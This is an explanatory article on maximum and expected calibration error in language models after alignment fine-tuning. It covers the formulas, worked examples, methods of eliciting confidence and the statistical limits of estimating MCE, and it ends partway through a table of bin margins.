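# Maximum calibration error of large language models after alignment fine-tuning, and what it implies for reliability

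## What is maximum calibration error, and what is alignment fine-tuning?

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy at any level of confidence. It is calculated by grouping answers given with about the same confidence, then comparing that confidence with the share of the group that is correct. Alignment fine-tuning trains a language model, which at first only continues text, to be an assistant that follows instructions and gives the kind of answer people prefer. Almost every model in public use has gone through it. This training changes the probabilities the model assigns to words, so confidence that matched accuracy beforehand may not match it afterwards.

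### Confidence and calibration

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) introduces calibration with a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days. If it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is calibrated at 70%. If it rains on only 50, the forecaster is overconfident at that level, and if it rains on 90, underconfident. Even with a calibrated forecaster, about three in ten of these days should be dry, so calibration can only be judged over many forecasts.

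With a language model, questions take the place of days. The model's confidence is the probability of being right that it attaches to an answer, whether one reads that number off the model's internal probabilities or simply asks the model for it (the two need not agree). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

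If a model is perfectly calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at confidence 0.8 should be right. No real model meets this condition exactly, and researchers measure how far each model is from it.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right 55% of the time and always has confidence 0.55 is perfectly calibrated, while a model that is right 90% of the time with confidence 0.99 is more accurate but poorly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that checking calibration requires only a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and that most benchmarks already supply both. The paper also reviews the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds calibration figures in none of them. Public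 knowledge of current models' calibration therefore comes mostly from outside researchers.

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis, with one point for each group of answers with similar confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. The forecaster who said 70% and got rain on half the days has a point at 0.70 across and 0.50 up, which is below the diagonal and therefore overconfident. (*Calibration in Deep Learning*, a survey by Wang (2023), labels the two sides the wrong way round in its text.) The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, a weakness that matters a good deal for MCE.

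### Expected and maximum calibration error

Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a test set will seldom hold many answers at exactly 0.731. Researchers get round this by cutting the scale into bands, called bins, and pooling the answers in each. Write $B_m$ for the answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ for their number and $N$ for the number of answers altogether. Let $\text{conf}(B_m)$ be the mean confidence in the bin and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of its answers that are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

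$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

MCE drops the weights and keeps only the worst bin:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

On a reliability diagram, each gap is the vertical distance from a point to the diagonal. Both measures are 0 for a perfectly calibrated model, and papers report them as either fractions or percentages. The absolute value drops the direction of the error, so an MCE of 0.30 may come from a bin where the model is overconfident or underconfident.

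Both formulas come from *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014), though later work usually cites their 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. The original measures were for yes-or-no classifiers. In each of ten bins, they compared the mean predicted probability of "yes" with the share of cases where "yes" was true. Guo and colleagues adapted them to networks that choose among many labels by looking only at the chosen label and whether it was right. Language model research uses this version, which changes what a low probability means. A 0.05 in the original setting can be a confident and correct "no", whereas an answer with confidence 0.05 is, by the model's own estimate, almost certainly wrong.

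Guo and colleagues use MCE because people may want to limit the worst case in high-risk uses. Ideally, they would measure the largest gap at any exact confidence $p$, without bins, and the binned MCE is an estimate of that gap. *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training better-calibrated classifiers, agrees that the worst deviation often matters more than the average when the stakes are high, but it leaves MCE out of its results because a few bins with few predictions can dominate it.

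With the same answers in the same bins, MCE can never be smaller than ECE. Call the gap in each bin $g_m$ and its share of the answers $w_m$. The shares add up to 1, so

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m w_m g_m \;\le\; \sum_m w_m \max_k g_k = \max_k g_k = \text{MCE}.$$

ECE is a weighted average of the gaps in the occupied bins and MCE is the largest of those gaps, so ECE cannot exceed MCE. The two are equal only when every occupied bin has the same gap. Rothblum and Yona (2022) point out in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* that a guarantee that MCE stays below some value therefore also applies to ECE, if the bins stay fixed. When the bins differ, as when one paper reports MCE from ten bins and another reports ECE from fifteen, either value can be larger.

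A low ECE is only a weak guarantee of a low maximum calibration error. No single term $w_m g_m$ can be larger than the whole sum, so the gap in a bin is at most the ECE divided by that bin's share of the answers. This limit is useful for a bin with half the answers, but for a bin with 1% of them, an ECE of 0.01 allows a gap of 1, the largest possible.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and its confidences fall into four bins.

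| Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 480 | 0.95 | 384 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.072 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.118. Because the model is overconfident in every bin, the ECE also equals its mean confidence, 0.798, minus its overall accuracy, 0.680. The MCE is 0.30 and comes entirely from the 20 answers in the top row, which contribute about a twentieth of the ECE.

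If four of those 20 answers had been right instead of one, their accuracy would be 0.20 and their gap 0.15. The MCE would fall by half, to 0.15, while the ECE would barely change, to 0.115. Chance alone can easily shift three answers in a thousand, which is enough here to halve the reported MCE.

MCE is the largest gap at any confidence level, which may not be a level at which anyone relies on the model. Few people act on an answer at confidence 0.35, where the gap is 0.30. The gap in the bottom row may well be more harmful, because the confidence there implies one error in twenty and the true rate is one in five.

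Real measurements also show a low ECE alongside a high MCE, sometimes with a wider gap. On a test set of some 26,000 pictures of house numbers, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.44% and an MCE of 19.36% for one network, using the same 15 bins. The network was right 98% of the time, so almost all its predictions very likely fell in the highest bins, leaving few in the others. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For a small image classifier, one method for correcting calibration lowered ECE from 3.02% to 1.59% but raised MCE from 8.02% to 82.35%. Guo and colleagues note that MCE seems very sensitive to the choice of bins and is poorly suited to small test sets, and the 82.35% figure very likely reflects these weaknesses.

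### What the two errors leave out

A model can have an ECE and MCE of zero even when its confidence gives no information about which answers to trust. In Pavlovic's example, a model sees ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and labels every picture a cat with confidence 0.7. Its accuracy is also 0.7, so there is no gap in the one occupied bin and both measures are zero. Researchers usually report one or two further measures to catch such cases.

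The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one; lower is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that it is lowest only when the probabilities match the true ones, so a model gains nothing by giving its average accuracy as the confidence for every answer. In the four-bin example, if each answer has exactly its bin's mean confidence, the model's Brier score is 0.212. Replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy, 0.68, lowers ECE to 0 but slightly worsens the Brier score, to 0.218. The overconfident model gets the better Brier score because its high-confidence answers are right more often than its low-confidence ones.

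AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that separation by itself. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The four-bin model scores about 0.67, counting ties as half a win, and the model that always has confidence 0.68 scores 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this combination, an ECE of zero with an AUROC of 0.5, and reports both measures for that reason.

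AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so relabelling the four bins with their true accuracies (0.05, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80) would remove the calibration error without changing AUROC. Poor calibration with a decent AUROC is therefore easier to fix than an AUROC of 0.5, which no order-preserving relabelling can raise. With a decent AUROC, the confidences already tend to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, and only their values need correcting.

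### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that came next. The result is called a base model.

Next-token prediction pushes a model towards calibration because its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026, *Know When You're Wrong*). A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could reduce its loss just by lowering those probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining should make improvements this easy.

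The argument holds even if the model has not found the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that a predictor has low calibration error, in a smoothed sense that does not use bins, whenever no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce the loss by much. This loss must be measured on new data. Guo and colleagues trained their image classifiers with the same kind of loss and found many of them overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence, and its accuracy on new images does not rise to match.

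Post-training is everything done to the base model after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses, and is called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions paired with good answers. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but a much narrower range of text.

Preference training comes next and uses judgments about which of several responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without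 a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The preferences don't always come directly from people. The DPO data for Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, included 125,000 pairs ranked by a fixed heuristic and another 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer, such as by running a unit test or comparing a number with the known solution. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on earlier models from the same institute, introduced RLVR under that name as a new final stage. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste against a learned judge, and RLVR as teaching judgment against a program.

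Strictly speaking, alignment fine-tuning covers SFT and preference training, which aim to make the model follow instructions and human preferences. RLVR is also post-training, but it aims at correct answers to checkable problems. Released assistants have often had all three. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, for example, both run SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, so comparing either assistant with its base model measures the joint effect of the three stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two main branches, one for long reasoning and one for ordinary instructions, that each go through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. It also describes an experiment that skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

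## How is a confidence obtained from a language model?

A language model, with or without fine-tuning, does not produce a confidence along with each answer. Researchers have to choose a method for obtaining one, and different methods can give different numbers for the same answer from the same model. A calibration error therefore depends on both the model and the method. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, sort the methods into four families: reading token probabilities, having the model state its confidence, comparing the meanings of several answers, and examining the model's internal workings. Six common methods do not examine the internal workings, and one sample question can illustrate all six.

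The question is which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Neptune. The correct answer is Jupiter, whose day lasts just under ten hours, and Saturn is a close second.

### Reading token probabilities

With a multiple-choice question, the simplest method is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. The prompt contains the question and its options and ends with "Answer:". Suppose the model's next-token probabilities are 0.02 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.03 for D, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.80, gives normalized probabilities of 0.025, 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0375. The model's answer is B, with confidence 0.75.

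Normalizing over the answer letters hides how much probability went to other tokens. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) notes that assistants usually open with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure", so the letters may hold only a small part of the total probability. Normalized probabilities also measure each option only relative to the others. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on ordinary lettered questions, but that replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

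Without options, the model answers in its own words and the researcher averages the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, define this confidence, for a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, as

$$c(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If a model writes "Jupiter" as two tokens with probabilities 0.60 and 0.98, averaging them gives a confidence of 0.79. Multiplying them gives 0.59, the probability of producing exactly this answer. Many researchers prefer the average because the product shrinks as answers get longer, but extra words can inflate the average. If the model writes "The planet with the shortest day is Jupiter" and each of the seven words before the name has probability 0.95, the average rises to 0.91, even though the probabilities for "Jupiter" are the same.

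Averaging token log-probabilities instead of summing them can greatly change the measured calibration error. On a set of school science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.383 for one 8-billion-parameter model with averaging and 0.576 with summing. For Phi-2, the choice made almost no difference (0.134 and 0.131).

The confidence read from token probabilities also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five open assistants on four question sets (20 combinations). They then kept the answers and their right-or-wrong verdicts fixed and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probabilities. Mean confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.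 The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Average ECE was almost the same, at 0.309 and 0.308, because it ignores the direction of the error. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt also changed how the answers ranked by confidence.

### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true. The researcher shows the model the question and the answer "Jupiter", asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probability of each letter. If A gets 0.72 and B gets 0.18, normalizing gives a P(True) of 0.80. The method works on free-text answers of any length because the model always replies with a single token. In their tests on base models, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5 when the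 prompt contained no examples. Calibration improved when they added worked examples and, on short-answer tasks, when they also showed the model several of its own answers before asking it to evaluate one.

A researcher can also just ask for a percentage. If the model writes "Jupiter, 90%", its confidence is 0.90. This needs no access to token probabilities, so it works with any commercial chatbot. But the number is itself made of tokens, and the written figure shows only one of several the model might have produced. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way round this. It starts the number with "0.", reads the normalized probability $P(d)$ of each possible next digit $d$, and averages over the digits:

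$$c = 0.05 + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d).$$

Adding 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its range. If the probability is 0.6 for the digit 9, 0.3 for 8 and 0.1 for 5, the confidence is 0.88.

The confidence percentages that models state often vary little. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked in the simplest way, whether their answers are right or wrong. That puts nearly all their answers into the top confidence bin.

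On a verbal scale, the model picks a phrase and the researcher turns it into a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and space them evenly from 0 to 1, so "high" counts as 0.83 and "very high" as 1.0. Some of the measured error may come from the researcher's choice of spacing. If the answers a model rates "very high" are right 90% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10, but it would be zero if the researcher had set "very high" to 0.90.

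### Counting repeated answers

The sixth method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and take the share of responses that give an answer as the confidence in that answer. If seven of ten responses are Jupiter, two Saturn and one Neptune, the confidence in Jupiter is 0.7. This method uses neither token probabilities nor what the model states about its own confidence. When the model replies with only a letter, the share approaches that letter's normalized probability as the number of samples grows, provided the sampling doesn't alter the model's probabilities. When the model reasons first, the share also reflects how often different lines of reasoning lead to the same answer.

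Counting how often a model gives each answer across repeated attempts involves choices. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on entrance-exam problems, some with several right options, and gives the example of four attempts that answer AB, nothing, B and AC. It assigns confidence 1/2 to A, 1/2 to B, 1/4 to C and 0 to D. This includes the empty attempt in the denominator. Without it, the confidences for A, B and C would be 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. With free text, someone must also decide which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a related measure, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how spread out they are over the groups. Tan and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 so that they can compute an ECE, but the rescaled value does not estimate the chance of being right, so a large ECE is less surprising for it than for a stated percentage.

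Agreement among a model's answers can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 very hard science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but 50 questions are too few to tell which signal is best. On 50 competition mathematics problems, which the model almost always got wrong, it gave a usable stated confidence only three times, with an average of 0.92.

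### Scoring the top answer or every option

The letter method gives four probabilities for the sample question. Top-answer scoring keeps only the 0.75 for B and counts it as right. All-option scoring keeps all four, counting 0.75 as right and 0.025, 0.1875 and 0.0375 as wrong. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes top-answer scoring as the most common form. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used it and reported that GPT-4 was right on 93% of answers whose average confidence was 0.96. Kadavath and colleagues use both in one paper, with all-option scoring for their calibration charts and top-answer scoring for their ECE.

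The two errors are not comparable, and neither is reliably the larger. Suppose a model always gives its top answer 0.7 and the other three options 0.1 each, and its top answer is right 40% of the time. Top-answer scoring gives an ECE of 0.30. With all-option scoring, a quarter of the confidences are at 0.7, with the same gap of 0.30. The rest are at 0.1. The right answer is among them on 60% of questions, so 20% of these options are right and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is then

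$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.30) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.10) = 0.15,$$

half as large, for the same model and the same probabilities. The MCE happens to be 0.30 either way.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in any option it is shown, and its own answers are right 90% of the time. Its top-answer ECE and MCE are both 0. Under all-option scoring, both are 0.65, because the model states 90% confidence but only one option in four is right.

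Earlier research on classifiers found a similar split. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) constructs a classifier that is calibrated for each class separately but not on its top answers. This class-by-class scoring differs from all-option scoring of letters, which usually pools the classes. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two correction methods. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites work in which temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one fitted number, did better than a more flexible correction on top answers but worse class by class.

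With top-answer scoring, ECE also depends on the model's accuracy, as *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. If a model has the same confidence $q$ in every answer and an accuracy $a$ below $q$, its ECE is $q - a$. Two models that are 100% confident in every answer, one right 60% of the time and the other 90%, have ECEs of 0.40 and 0.10, though their confidence is identical. This complicates comparisons between an assistant and its base model, because training often changes accuracy as well as confidence. All-option scoring removes this effect, since a quarter of the options are right whichever model judges them, and two models fully confident in every option would both score 0.75. But it tests a different ability. Yang and colleagues distinguish generative calibration, where a model rates the answer it gave, from evaluative calibration, where it rates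 candidates from a shared pool.

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

The best-known comparison of methods is *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, the leading aligned models of the time, on three sets of factual questions. The models' stated confidences were typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. Many later papers cite this result as a reason to ask aligned models for their confidence directly.

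On newer open models, stated confidence is only sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities. Tan and colleagues used Tian's prompt and found a comparable improvement on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.27 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.20 with OLMo 2 7B, against 0.45 and 0.44 for mean token probability. On TriviaQA, which Tian and colleagues had also used, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other for both models. Kim and Kang, also using Tian's prompt, found stated confidence worse on average, with an ECE of 0.433 against about 0.31 for token probabilities. When they changed the prompt for reading the token probabilities, the method with the lower ECE changed in 8 of their 20 combinations. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes the wider literature similarly, with systematic overconfidence,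 large effects of the prompt and no method that is always best.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem at first to contradict Tian's result outright. They tested six open assistants, mainly to compare them with their base models, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For each question they presented all four options in turn and asked for a confidence in each. These are the ECEs with the chat format that assistants normally use:

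| Model | Letter probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Stated percentages do worst for five of the six models, by a wide margin for most. But Tian and colleagues asked each model about its own answer, while here three of every four confidences are for a wrong option. The chat format also presented each option as the model's own reply, which itself raises confidence. The "stated" percentage here was the most likely label from "0%" to "100%", after a correction for label length, whereas Tian and colleagues had the model write a number freely.

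The scoring alone could account for errors of this size. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Averaged over the six models, they added up to between roughly 198% and 315%, depending on the method. That is a mean confidence of 0.50 to 0.79 per option, although only a quarter of the options are right. An ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between overall confidence and overall accuracy, so the average ECE must be at least 0.25 for the lowest sum and 0.54 for the highest. The letter probabilities have an advantage here because they cannot add up to more than 1.

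Llama 3.1 8B shows how much it matters whether every answer option is scored or only the model's answer. If it was overconfident at every level, its ECE of 0.51 implies a mean stated confidence of about 0.76 over all the options. Its top answers on the same test were right 69% of the time, so if it had stated 0.76 for those too, its average overconfidence on them would have been only 0.07. Tan and colleagues measured this model on MMLU with one confidence per question, for the answer it gave, and the order of the methods reversed, with an ECE of 0.30 for P(True) and 0.20 for stated confidence. Mean token probability beat both, at 0.11. Their prompts also differed, so the scoring may not explain the reversal.

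Tian's finding and the MMLU table can therefore both be right. A model's stated confidence may roughly match how often its own answers are correct, yet hardly fall when someone shows the model a wrong answer. Kim and Kang found direct evidence of this weakness when they supplied answers for the models to rate. The correct answer received on average only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. It received less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. The top-answer error is the relevant one for someone who asks a chatbot a question and then asks how sure it is. The all-option error is closer to what matters for someone who pastes in an answer from elsewhere and asks whether it is right.

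## How accurately can maximum calibration error be estimated?

Researchers have to estimate MCE from a limited number of answers, and two errors push the estimate in opposite directions. Chance makes some bins look worse than they are, and because MCE is the gap in the worst bin, it tends to come from one of these, which pushes the estimate up. Each bin also pools answers with different confidences, so overconfidence in one part of a bin can cancel underconfidence in another, which pushes the estimate down. Larger bins reduce the first error but worsen the second.

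### Sampling noise

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, and a researcher sorts the answers by confidence and cuts them into 11 bins of about 91. If the model's true accuracy in a bin is $a$ and the bin holds $n$ answers, the observed accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

which is 0.052 when $a$ is 0.5 and $n$ is 91. It is smaller when accuracy is high: 0.042 at 80% and 0.023 at 95%.

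The largest of 11 such random errors is on average about 1.9 standard errors from zero. If accuracy is near 50% in every bin, this model's measured MCE will therefore be about 0.10, although its true MCE is 0. Its measured ECE will be only about 0.04, because ECE averages the gaps across bins. Both measures are biased upwards because they use absolute values, so a bin adds a positive gap whether its accuracy is too high or too low by chance. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives this explanation for ECE, and the effect is stronger for a maximum.

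Noise also inflates the estimate when the model really is miscalibrated. If the model were overconfident by exactly 0.10 in each of the 11 bins, its observed MCE would average about 0.18. The inflation is much smaller when one bin is far worse than the others, because that bin then has the largest observed error in almost every sample, and noise is as likely to lower that error as to raise it.

How far could the observed MCE be from the true one? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a limit that holds whatever the true accuracies are. For $n$ independent answers in one bin,

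$$P\bigl(|\text{observed accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $B$ bins, the chance that at least one of them is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, $2Be^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. (This step is called a union bound.) Setting the sum to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin that holds for all bins at once with at least 95% probability:

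$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

For 11 bins of 91 answers each, the error bound for each bin's gap is $\sqrt{\ln(440)/182} \approx 0.18$. If every bin's observed gap is within this bound, the observed MCE is also within 0.18 of the true MCE, which is the value that unlimited answers in the same bins would give. An observed MCE of 0.10 is then compatible with any true value from 0 to 0.28.

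The formula also gives the number of questions that a smaller margin requires. For a margin of 0.05, each bin needs $6.09 / (2 \times 0.05^2)$, or about 1,218 answers, and 11 bins need about 13,400 questions. Halving the margin again would take four times as many. Fewer bins help a good deal:

| Bins | Answers per bin, of 1,000 | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Average MCE if perfectly calibrated | 95% margin | Questions for a margin of 0.05 |
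|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 5,300 |
| 11 | about 91 | 0.052 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 13,400 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.071 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 26,700 |

Hoeffding's margin is cautious because it has to hold for any set of accuracies. With 11 bins and accuracy near 50%, a perfectly calibrated model would exceed an MCE of 0.15 only about one time in twenty. Even so, two perfectly calibrated models tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions would differ in MCE by more than 0.05 by chance in roughly one comparison in six. Noise of this size matters for the few experiments that report MCE after fine-tuning, including one on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

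ECE is noisy at this sample size too. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of 15 languages and measured an English ECE of 4.6% for Llama 3. They then redrew the English questions at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the ECE each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 3.9% to 8.8%. The range extends much further above 4.6% than below it, probably because redrawing adds to the noise already in the original sample, and noise pushes ECE up.

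### Gaps hidden inside a bin

Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.7 to 0.8 and contains equal numbers of answers at 0.72 and 0.78. If the model is right on 52% of the first group and 98% of the second, the bin's mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.75. The gap is therefore zero, even though confidence is off by 0.20 in each group. Testing more questions would not reveal the problem, because the two errors cancel in the bin's average.

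*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that, for any choice of bins, some pattern of right and wrong answers gives a binned calibration error of zero even though the true error, as a root mean square, is at least 0.49. Apart from noise, binning cannot overstate the maximum error, because a bin's gap is the signed average of the gaps inside it and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

The paper also looked for hidden error in a real image classifier whose confidences had been corrected by Platt scaling (fitting an S-shaped curve to them). With 15 bins and 25,000 test images, the error appeared to be about 0.02, and with more bins it was at least twice as high. Noise also grows with the number of bins, so part of this rise may be noise rather than hidden error.

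Maximum calibration error is hardest to estimate when confidence varies continuously, because almost no two answers then share exactly the same confidence. Token probabilities taken directly from a language model vary this way, as does confidence after Platt scaling or temperature scaling. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* concludes that no finite number of bins can measure the true error of these scaling methods.

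Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that temperature scaling, and any other correction that maps different confidences to different confidences, cannot have a useful calibration guarantee that holds for every kind of data. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a similar limit on measuring calibration. If a model's confidences can take every value in some range around $c$, then for any method of estimating the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, there is some distribution of data on which its expected result is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$. At $c = 0.5$ that is 0.125, and more data does not reduce it.

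These are worst cases, in which accuracy jumps up and down between neighbouring confidences. Researchers get past them by assuming that it doesn't. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, assume that accuracy changes by at most $L$ times any change in confidence. With $B$ equal-width bins and $N$ questions altogether, the average difference between the measured and true ECE is then at most

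$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{N}}.$$

The first term bounds the miscalibration that averaging within bins can conceal, and it shrinks as the bins get narrower. The second bounds the noise and grows with the number of bins. Their total is smallest when the number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of $N$. The total then shrinks only as the cube root of $N$, so halving it takes eight times as many questions. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 questions, the best choice is about 23 bins and the bound is 0.27. The bound falls to 0.13 with 8,000 questions and 0.027 with a million. Actual errors may be much smaller, but Futami and Fujisawa note that the cube-root rate matches the best that any method can achieve under this assumption alone. They add that the two biases have opposite signs, so a measured ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true one.

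Their result concerns ECE, but the smoothness assumption also limits how much binning can understate MCE. If accuracy changes no faster than confidence, the gap between them can change by at most 0.2 across a bin of width 0.1. The largest gap at any confidence in an occupied bin can therefore exceed that bin's true average gap by no more than 0.2. That is still a large possible error, since typical MCE values are about that size.

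Even when accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, rare confidence levels make MCE harder to estimate than ECE. If only one answer in 10,000 has a confidence near 0.4, such answers barely affect ECE, but MCE may depend on them. A test of 1,000 questions will probably contain none.

### Equal-width and equal-sized bins

Most calibration studies use equal-width bins, such as ten bins that each cover a tenth of the scale. The number of answers in each bin then depends on the model, and some bins may be nearly empty. Suppose a test has 1,000 answers and one bin contains a single answer, at confidence 0.55. The gap in that bin is 0.45 if the answer is right and 0.55 if it is wrong, so the MCE is at least 0.45 even if the model is perfectly calibrated and the other 999 answers match their confidences exactly. The same answer adds about 0.0005 to the ECE. One wrong prediction at confidence 0.8235,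 alone in its bin, would be enough to produce the MCE of 82.35% that Guo and colleagues reported for a corrected image classifier.

A margin for each bin shows when this has happened. Gupta and colleagues prove that intervals based on each bin's own count and spread can hold for all bins simultaneously. Hoeffding's formula, with each bin's own $n$, gives a simpler version. Here it is applied to the earlier example of 1,000 answers in four bins, whose MCE was 0.30:

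| Answers | Mean confidence | Observed gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
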